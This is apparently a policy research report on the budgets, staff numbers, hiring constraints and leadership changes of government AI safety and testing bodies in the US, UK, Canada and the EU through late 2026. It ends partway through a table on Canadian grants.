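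AI is the only research area for which NIST requests new activity. Quantum research would fall from $90 million to $62 million, biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million, and basic measurement science by about a fifth. The centre would grow from 0.6 per cent of NIST's budget to 3.2 per cent, but the agency would have less money for the contracts, recruitment and laboratories on which a small unit usually depends.

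### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026) and sent it to the full House two days later. The committee kept the manufacturing programme but offered $725.4 million for laboratory research, $3.8 million less than the president requested and $118.5 million less than NIST received in FY2026. To give the centre $27 million from that total, NIST would have to cut its other research by more than the president proposed.

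The Senate took six months longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill, along with four others, on 12 November. McKenzie (2026) wrote in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the release ended "a long delay" for the science agencies. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is less than the House total, but the House figure includes $275 million in earmarks, and the Senate summary does not list earmarks separately. The text is a draft that the committee published before voting on it.

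Neither chamber's total determines the centre's budget. As in FY2026, NIST could receive more than the president requested and still be told to spend no more than $10 million on the centre. That limit would appear in the committees' explanatory text, and the two chambers would have to agree on it before it took effect.

The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group for researchers, describes the talks as still under way. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate and stop them from starting new activities, so the centre probably cannot begin the expansion the president requested. The centre may also have less money than a year ago, because last year's rate does not include the loan.

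Congress could pass a full bill, another short stopgap or, as in FY2025, a continuing resolution for the whole year. Under a full-year resolution, the centre would get about 40 per cent of what the president requested if NIST kept its funding at $10 million or $11 million. IFP suggests that NIST could also draw on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year, and sell evaluation work to other agencies.

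### Why an authorised $100 million is not $100 million

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise a much larger sum for the centre, $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. It would also establish the centre in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill on 25 June 2026.

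Roll Call reported that Obernolte thought his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's list of duties. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, so the bill the committee approved did not include that sum. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and that the right amount would be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but was wary of endangering the bill.

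Even if Congress authorised $100 million for the centre in the final law, the centre's funding would still depend on the appropriations committees. If they again wrote "up to $10 million", the centre would get at most $10 million.

Congress can also fund a body without specifically authorising it, and has done so for the centre since FY2024. An authorisation puts the centre in statute and gives supporters a number to cite when they ask the appropriators for money. A low number can work against the centre, and the $20 million in the bill is $7 million less than the president has requested for FY2027.

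Another clause in the bill would make the whole section expire five years after it became law. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, the section would lapse in early 2032, partway through the last of the six years for which it authorises funding. A further clause would require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress a yearly report that includes the centre's budget. If the committees published these reports, the public would have a regular official figure for the centre alone, which it has lacked since 2023.

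A separate bill, the EPIC Act, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, including the centre's work, for example by paying for fellowships. IFP favours the idea as an addition to appropriations. Any such money would be additional to the sums in the table below. An institute that tests companies' products would need rules on which companies could give.

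### Asked and granted, by year

The table compares requests with what Congress provided, but the two sums rarely cover the same thing, so a percentage seldom makes sense. The FY2025 request covered more than the centre, and the FY2026 grant is a maximum. The last column shows the loan separately because Congress did not appropriate it to the centre.

| Financial year | Asked | Granted by Congress | Share granted | Loan |
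|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Nothing by name, as the request came before the centre | $10m | No request to compare | None |
| FY2025 | $47.7m extra for the centre and other AI work | No increase in NIST's laboratory money | 0% of the increase | About $4m to $5m |
| FY2026 | Unclear for the centre; a $325m cut for NIST as a whole | Up to $10m, within at least $55m for NIST's AI work | Unknown | About $5m to $6m |
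| FY2027 | $27m | Undecided on 5 December 2026 | About 40% if last year's rate continues | None known |

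## Staff counts in Britain and the United States against hiring targets

The UK institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, but it is unclear whether it met the target on time. The US centre is much smaller, and its headcount is uncertain. The closest thing it has to a hiring target is the 34 new posts in the president's FY2027 budget request, which Congress has not yet funded.

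### From one researcher to more than 100

When the tech investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the UK institute, DSIT had one AI researcher, who advised the technology secretary on policy. Hogarth recalled this in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

At first Hogarth measured the team by its combined experience. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reported that the research team had tripled and had 150 years of frontier AI research experience. By January 2024 the total was 168 years, and Hogarth called it the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure. Total experience is a poor guide to how much work a team can do, because one recruit with 18 years' experience would account for the whole increase.

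By 5 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed "to grow to a team of 50-60 by the end of the year" (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The target most naturally means 50 to 60 technical researchers, although "team" could include other staff. By late May the institute had more than 30.

The UK institute had therefore added at least eight researchers in three and a half months. At that pace it would have ended 2024 with just under 50, slightly short of the target. The general election that summer may have slowed hiring further. During the campaign, the government paused recruitment for another AI unit, then run by the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Allen and Adamson's estimate that the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each in autumn 2024 is not much help, because it is lower than the number the UK institute had reported in May.

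The team eventually grew well past 60. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for a new head, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The permanent secretary repeated "over 100" in DSIT's annual report a month later. That figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether the team was growing or shrinking.

| Date | Number | Group |
|---|---|---|
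| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT |
| December 2023 | About 120 | All of DSIT's dedicated AI teams, including the institute |
| February 2024 | 23 | The institute's technical researchers |
| February 2024 | About 200 | The institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | The institute's technical researchers |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | The institute's technical staff |
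| June 2026 | About 200 | All the institute's staff |

The two figures of about 200 cover different groups. The first comes from a minister's written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It counts the institute's staff together with the officials who work on AI regulation, strategy and international relations. If it counted only the institute's staff, the institute would not have grown in more than two years.

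The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published a few weeks before the job advert, reports that the institute has "roughly 100 employees". The newspaper probably used the technical staff count for the whole organisation. If so, dividing the institute's £60 million allocation for 2026–27 by that number gives £600,000 per employee, when the correct figure is about £300,000.

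### How Britain recruits

In January 2024 the institute advertised for research engineers and scientists on Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site, according to a WiredGov listing from the time. The civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which is slow. Specialists in frontier AI are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

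The Civil Service Commission regulates civil service hiring and can legally exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 it began testing a faster version of this exemption, called a class approval, with the institute. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) defines a class approval as permission to make several exceptional appointments under set conditions, before the department has identified the people and without a separate application for each.

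At first the institute could hire only a few people this way. The conditions covered the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, then expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's limit on exceptional appointments. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

It is unclear how many of the institute's staff came through this route. The commission publishes approved exceptions only for Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above, so most researchers would not appear in its lists.

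These exemptions give departments specialist skills "for a fixed period", so some of the institute's growth is temporary. If the average stay were two years, a technical team of 100 would need 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. The June 2026 adverts suggest that the institute expects its scientific leaders to leave sooner than its administrators. The expected minimum stay, which is not binding, is three years for the Director but only one year in the AI Security Institute's advert *Chief Research Officer*.

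The Director and the Chief Research Officer are equal co-leaders, but the two adverts offer the Director £100,000 to £162,500 a year and the Chief Research Officer £230,000 to £240,000. With the employer's pension contribution, the Chief Research Officer's post costs almost £300,000 a year.

Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The New York Times. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance" as part of their normal pay. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base salary, excluding the allowance. In one research advert, the institute places the job outside the civil service's pay scale for digital and data staff because it needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

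This is still much less than AI companies pay. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical experts into government despite the lower salaries, and warn it against spreading them too thinly.

The early hires helped attract others. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford University. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving joined about six months later, and the careers page now lists him as a former chief scientist.

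The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some jobs also require security clearance. The lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California can therefore start work but may have to wait years for access to the most sensitive projects.

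In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, to work closely with the US centre and recruit people who would not move to London. It promised to advertise jobs there soon. It is unclear how many people the office has ever employed. The careers page lists London and six other British cities as places to work, but not San Francisco, and every job visible on the AI Security Institute vacancy list in October 2026 was in London.

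At least four of the eight entries on that list were invitations to express interest in future work, so the number of adverts doesn't show how many approved posts are unfilled.

### A unit in the same department that could not hire fast enough

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) builds AI tools for the civil service and does not test models for danger. Like the institute, it needed AI engineers, and it moved to the same department as the institute after the 2024 general election. Its budget and staff figures for the same year are public.

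The unit started in November 2023 with 30 staff, according to *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024). Three months later the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised 70. In September 2024 the AI minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that the unit had 43 (Parallel Parliament, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). An MP then asked when it would reach 70. Clark replied on 10 October, more than three months after the election, that recruitment had stopped for the pre-election period and would "resume shortly", but gave no date for reaching 70 (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

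Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report on how this affected the unit's budget. The unit spent £5 million of its £12 million in 2024–25, including £3.7 million on salaries, and had 46 employees in June 2025. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT put the underspend down mainly to "delays in recruitment". The department later told reporters that it did not recognise "these claims about hiring issues", which is hard to reconcile with its own explanation.

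Recent adverts had drawn nearly 250 applicants, so the delay in hiring probably came from the selection process, or from candidates who were unsuitable or went elsewhere.

The empty posts directly explain only part of the £7 million underspend. The average salary was £67,300, and pension and National Insurance contributions would bring the cost to about £95,000 per person. Seventy people for a full year would then have cost around £6.6 million, £2.9 million more than the unit spent on pay. The other £4.1 million or so must have been budgeted for things like computing, software and contracts.

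DSIT's explanation can still be right if the missing staff would have placed those contracts and used that computing. In a small technical unit, one unfilled post can delay far more spending than the salary for that post. Some of the unit's costs may also have moved to another budget during the year, because it became part of the Government Digital Service in January 2025, according to the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*.

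The unit had grown to about 60 people by July 2026, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* page. That was about ten short of a target set almost two and a half years earlier.

The UK institute might have underspent in the same way in its first two years, when it was also hiring almost from scratch, but its spending for those years is unknown. It has recruited faster than the incubator. Likely reasons include higher pay, the class approvals and the appeal of working on models before their release. The institute's £145,000 pay ceiling is more than twice the incubator's average salary.

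### The US centre

The US centre's staff count is unclear. Allen and Adamson estimated 20 to 30 in 2024, and the best other evidence is the centre's budget. NIST's FY2027 request allows $5.1 million in pay and benefits for 25 new full-time equivalents, or about $204,000 each. If the centre spent its entire $11 million base on staff at that rate, it could employ about 54 people. If it spent 32 per cent on pay, as NIST plans for the new money, it could employ about 17. These are rough limits and exclude anyone paid through the Technology Modernization Fund loan.

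On these figures, the 34 posts in the request would roughly double or triple the centre's staff. Even if Congress funds them, federal pay limits may make them hard to fill.

The ordinary federal pay scale in the Washington area topped out at $195,200 in 2025. IFP expects the centre to need that much for a typical scientist or engineer and more for senior researchers. NIST would have to hire the senior researchers under special rules for senior scientists or for jobs outside the normal competitive service. But NIST budgets an average of $204,000 per person including benefits, which means salaries well below the limit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the government probably could not keep hundreds of specialists at market pay under existing rules. It proposes arrangements for bringing in outside experts quickly in a crisis.

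The UK institute's pay limit of £145,000 is almost the same in dollars, about $195,000 by The New York Times's conversion, so pay limits alone are unlikely to explain why the British institute is so much larger. Budget and the rules on who can apply matter more. NIST advertised a research scientist post as an "IT Specialist" job open only to US citizens. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, and the UK institute can hire them. Applicants to NIST also had to use the federal jobs site, and reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

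The centre also relies on people who are not its employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs. Other agencies can lend staff, known as detailees, sometimes free of charge. IFP also suggests temporary assignments from outside the federal government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP considers such measures useful stopgaps but too small even for a limited version of the centre.

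The TRAINS Taskforce gives outside experts a formal role in testing AI models for national security risks. It includes people from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST reported in May 2026 that the taskforce had continued to expand. Its members belong to their own agencies, so a count of the centre's employees would not include them.

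Contractors are even harder to count. In the FY2027 expansion, NIST plans to spend $5.1 million on research contracts and other outside services, the same amount as on new staff. Some of the contract money will pay for testers and engineers, but it is unclear how many.

### What the counts leave out

"Technical staff" leaves out about half of the UK institute, including policy advisers, operations staff and people who work with the security services. The term is also broader than "technical researchers", the one used in 2024. For example, the institute has recruited a workplace technology engineer who does technical work but belongs to the operations team. If "technical staff" includes jobs like that, the rise from 23 to more than 100 partly reflects a wider definition.

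IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker and cites the UK institute as a comparable case. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support workers. The UK institute has up to 100 non-technical staff, but many do policy work, which IFP appears to count separately.

The staff counts exclude outside researchers whom the institute pays. By February 2024 it was working with more than 20 partner organisations, some of which helped build its tests. Its Alignment Project has since awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world.

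Headcounts include part-timers as full members of staff and don't show when people joined. If the incubator had hired 27 people on the last day of March 2025, it would have ended the financial year with its full 70 staff but spent less than half its budget.

Officials and journalists mix headcounts with full-time equivalents, which usually leave out people who are not on the payroll. Clark described the incubator's 43 staff as an "equivalent headcount", while the 46 reported for June 2025 were "employees". If a few of the 46 worked part-time, the unit may not have grown in those nine months.

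DSIT can give a precise staff count for a small unit when an MP asks. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records a minister's figure of 32.9 full-time equivalents for the department's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit at the end of 2023–24. DSIT (2026) also publishes monthly headcounts and pay costs, with payroll and non-payroll staff separate, but only for the department as a whole. Those totals may no longer include the institute's staff, because the government's page *AI Security Institute* now places it in the Cabinet Office.

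## Reports of layoffs, hiring freezes and short-term funding, and their effects

In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss roughly 500 people and that the cuts would gut the US centre. Two weeks later NIST dismissed 73 people, probably none of them from the centre. Directors who stayed only briefly, year-by-year funding from Congress and a June 2026 order to stop publishing test results have limited the centre's work more than the dismissals. In Britain, a new government abolished the UK institute's parent department in July 2026, but there is no sign so far that the institute has lost money or staff.

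### From 497 planned dismissals to 73

New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually a year or two, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily than established staff. In early 2025 the Trump administration used this rule to shrink agencies quickly. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the US centre was especially exposed because most of its staff were recent hires.

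The figure of 497 planned dismissals at NIST comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on 19 February and based on unnamed sources. It would have been about 15 per cent of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, put the number at "as many as roughly 500" and reported that some staff had received verbal notices but that officials had not settled the final scope. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, later wrote that President Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss 497 people, although the figure was a leaked estimate.

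On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one in seven of the number reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff.

| | Reported as planned, 19 February 2025 | Reported as carried out, 4 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 497 | 73 |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of R&D staff | 42 people |
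| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 | Not listed |
| US centre | "Gutted" | "So far been spared" |

The last entry comes from Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), which attributes the centre's survival to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and its staff's technical expertise. The number dismissed at the centre was therefore probably zero, but this is not an official figure, and "so far" covers only the period up to 4 March.

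The threat alone may have led people to leave the centre. Its researchers could easily find better-paid work elsewhere, and for two weeks the press reported that they were about to lose their jobs. The government had spent the previous year trying to attract people like them. Lawfare reports that federal agencies had hired 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 data scientists, engineers and other experts in the year to September 2025. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that some staff did leave the centre but gives no number or dates, so those departures cannot be linked to the threat.

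### The hiring freeze, the shutdown and the late budget

President Trump froze civilian hiring across the federal government on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze until mid-October. National security jobs were exempt, but it is unclear whether the centre obtained any exemptions. A freeze does more damage to a new body that has filled only half its posts than to an established laboratory that loses a few people a year.

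The hiring freeze may be why NIST's AI teams committed a much smaller share of their FY2025 money than its quantum researchers did. It applied to both, but the AI teams had presumably planned more recruitment. Managers may also have delayed contracts while the administration decided what the centre was for.

Congress then failed to pass a budget for FY2026 on time, and much of the government closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025. During a shutdown, agencies without funding stop most work, and the staff they send home get back pay afterwards. It is unclear how many people at the centre kept working. If all of them stopped, the centre lost 43 days, or 12 per cent of the year, and saved nothing on salaries.

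A late budget can lead to an underspend even if managers do everything right. A stopgap law funded NIST until 23 January 2026, when the president signed its full-year budget with a little over eight months of the financial year left. If the centre had advertised a new post that day and filled it six months later, which is quick for a job with security checks, it would have spent about $39,000 on the post by the end of September. NIST budgets $204,000 a year for each new employee, including benefits.

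The same thing is happening again in FY2027, because the centre has been on stopgap funding since October.

### Why one-year money makes permanent hiring hard

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the three years to FY2026. The amount stayed the same, but managers could never count on it because Congress decided it each year.

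An engineer who joins on a permanent contract at $204,000 a year and stays for five years costs more than $1 million, of which Congress has provided at most the first year's money. If the budget falls after the engineer has passed probation, NIST has to use a formal layoff procedure to end the job, which generally protects long-serving staff and would take months. A careful manager therefore offers permanent contracts only to as many people as the lowest likely budget would support, and spends the rest on things that can stop at short notice.

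The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund makes this worse because its end date was known in advance. If the centre had spent the FY2026 share, about $5 million, on permanent staff, it would have had about 25 employees without funding on 1 October 2026. It could have kept them only by spending half of its $10 million a year from Congress on their pay. Temporary appointments, contractors and rented computing were much safer uses of the loan.

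The same risk may put off good candidates. A specialist who could earn several times as much at an AI company might accept lower pay for a secure job, or a short contract for high pay, but the centre may offer low pay and little security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and that this "does require resources". Short stints suit people on leave from a university or company, but the centre has to keep paying for recruitment and security checks, and it loses people just as they have learned how its tests work.

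Federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided, so they tend to sign computing contracts for one year with options to renew. Cloud companies give their largest discounts to customers who commit for several years. If a supplier took a third off for a three-year commitment, a customer spending $2 million a year would get computing worth $3 million at list prices, while the centre, paying year by year, would get only $2 million worth. The centre would also have a weaker claim on scarce chips.

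The length of the funding is not to blame for everything. Congress usually lets NIST keep unspent research money after the year ends, so the danger is a smaller sum next year, not the loss of this year's. NIST, which has more than $800 million a year for its laboratories, could also promise to find other work for 25 researchers if the centre's money ran out, although the cuts the president has proposed for FY2027 would make this harder.

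The UK institute hires many specialists for fixed periods even though its budget plan runs to March 2030. Longer funding would probably help the US centre recruit, but it wouldn't make every job there permanent.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, similarly argues for putting the centre into law, which would give it stability that "might help it attract more talent".

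### Directors who left and directors who never quite started

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, stepped down at the start of 2025 to run a private standards organisation. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, announced her departure in early February, before the reports of mass dismissals. In a June staff presentation, NIST (2025) listed an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of its standards office, all of whom the centre relied on for approvals.

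In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but dropped Burns within days. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press also reports that Burns was hired and then fired. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports instead that the Commerce Department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. An earlier article, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns would leave the centre altogether. The Daily Signal, the conservative news site that published it, later withdrew that line.

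The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department would name a new director "in the coming weeks". Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier, also became acting head of the centre.

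If the appointment was temporary from the start, Fall's exit was a planned handover. But on 8 November, 16 weeks later, the centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News. An acting director who also runs an agency of 3,400 people can keep existing tests going, but is badly placed to recruit senior scientists or agree a plan covering several years.

By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

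### What happened to the American work

The centre appears to have kept testing despite the cuts and departures, which suggests they did not cripple it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form. xAI was not a new partner, since it had already signed an unannounced agreement under the Biden administration. Two sources told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as before. According to Mitchell, Anthropic also credited the centre's researchers with testing the safeguards on its new models that summer.

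The centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 because the administration told it to, not for lack of money. It had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

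The letter also contains the closest thing to an explanation of the government's reasoning. On 2 June the president had signed an order for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models, in which the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the security concern and asked only that the centre be free to publish where possible.

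A halt in publication also undermines NIST's proposal to judge the centre's budget by the number of reports it publishes. If the order stands, that number will be zero with or without extra money, and a reader who saw only the number might think the centre had collapsed.

The critics therefore now worry less about staff numbers than about the centre's independence. Some people the Associated Press (AP) interviewed feared that the White House could soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but pointed to the president's new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a risk report that he had commissioned from outside advisers. There is less disagreement about money, since Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can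 certainly benefit from more resources".

Comparing the centre's output before and after February 2025 would give only weak evidence of the harm done by the turmoil, because the centre's job changed during the same months. Axios (2025) described the threatened dismissals as part of a broader policy shift, a week after Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In June 2025 the centre was renamed and became, in NIST's words, "industry's primary point of contact". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

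If the centre wrote fewer general guidelines after that and more evaluations of Chinese models, the change could reflect lost staff or new instructions, and a count of publications would not show which. Demand for its work also grew, because the models became much more capable and more companies agreed to testing, so the centre could publish more than before and still be understaffed.

The British institute is a poor control group for the US centre because both changed direction within months of each other. The British government renamed its institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and disinformation from its focus. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their latest models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. This is consistent with the smaller US centre doing less, but companies choose what to publish, and the centre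 may share its findings privately. The difference also reflects a gap in size that existed before the 2025 cuts.

The time the centre takes to finish the same tests after receiving each model would be better evidence of whether it has slowed down, and so would dated lists of vacancies or cancelled contracts. The government publishes none of these. Neither the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press nor the sources who spoke to Transformer described a particular test that the centre dropped because it lacked money or people.

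### Britain abolishes the UK institute's parent department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up DSIT. Responsibility for AI policy and the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where the institute joined the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The research funder UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit joined an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) summarises the official statement, which also set up an AI Taskforce in the same office as the institute. The Cabinet Office named the former science minister Patrick Vallance as the taskforce's chair on 24 July (*AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

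Peers raised the matter in the House of Lords within a day. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, argued that a reorganisation of this kind takes twelve months, long enough for three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson, for the government, replied that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet, and confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion budget would continue. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports no similar assurance about the institute's £60 million.

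Two industry groups, Startup Coalition and techUK, had warned Burnham that breaking up the department would slow the institute's work, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*. Ministers answered that science and AI should run through the whole of government, not sit in one department. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that critics expected slower policymaking across three departments, while supporters expected better coordination eventually. Most of these objections concern policy and legislation, which the institute does not handle. The institute also moved closer to the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI policy.

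On 3 August the Commons committee that had overseen DSIT wrote to three departments, and published the letter as Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026). Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that two weeks after the announcement it was still unclear where thousands of civil servants would go. The institute's staff did know their destination, although its website still listed it as part of DSIT at the end of November.

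There is no evidence that the move cut the institute's budget. In Britain a unit's money normally moves with it when it changes department, and the Treasury announced the additional £120 million three months after the break-up. The remaining risk is that the Cabinet Office will not keep to DSIT's plan of £60 million a year.

The effect on hiring is harder to judge. The Civil Service Commission had agreed the faster recruitment route with DSIT, and it is unclear whether that permission moved with the institute. If the Cabinet Office had to apply again, hiring may have slowed that autumn without affecting the headline numbers. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) put the institute's technical staff at "over a hundred". DSIT had given the same figure in July, so there was no obvious exodus, but the figure would still be accurate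 if the team had shrunk from 125 to 105.

The institute's leadership looks more settled than it did before the move. It had an interim director from September 2025 and was advertising for permanent leaders in June 2026. On 23 September, Jade Leung was appointed vice-chair, an additional senior post, and given a second role as security adviser to the new taskforce (Cabinet Office (2026), *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). By 30 November the institute had two directors, who wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

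The AI Security Institute's test counts are too vague to show a slowdown. In late 2025 a minister told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, and DSIT used the same number in July 2026. In a written answer of March 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament, the government added that before releasing their models, AI companies had fixed "a large number" of the weaknesses the institute found, but it again gave no total. In October the institute's website displayed a study of how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones in cyberattacks. The study found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Research like this takes months to prepare, so any delay caused by the break-up would probably not appear in the institute's publications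 until 2027.

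## Official records from Canada, France and the European Union

Canada has promised C$50 million over five years for its institute, and more than half of it goes to a research organisation outside the government. France opened its institute by joining up four existing public bodies, and it is unclear whether the institute has any budget or posts of its own. The EU AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, about half of them in the two units that enforce the EU's AI law. The office took about two years to reach its 2024 target of 140.

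### Canada: C$10 million a year, split three ways

The Canadian government announced the money on 7 April 2024. CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024) lists C$50 million for AI safety, alongside C$350 million for AI adoption and C$2 billion for computing. Allen and Adamson could not establish what period the money covered, but on 12 November the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) described the C$50 million as an "initial budget" over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, and the total is about 2 per cent of the C$2.4 billion AI package in that year's federal Budget.

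Three organisations receive the money. An office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry, oversees the research agenda and deals with institutes abroad. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, pays university researchers under an agreement with the government.

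Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, three months after the launch, that CIFAR gets C$27 million, or 54 per cent of the total. The ministry's office and the National Research Council share the remaining C$23 million, an average of C$4.6 million a year, but it is unclear how they divide it. The launch release gives no staff number. If an employee costs C$150,000 a year, C$4.6 million would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing or research contracts, so the institute's own team is probably much smaller.

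### What CIFAR has awarded

CIFAR started slowly, putting C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten of the projects received one-year grants of C$100,000 each, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, June 2025). The other C$1.4 million presumably went to two research networks that CIFAR launched in November, one on fake evidence in court cases and one on linguistic inequality.

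| Date | Award | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten one-year grants | C$1.0m |
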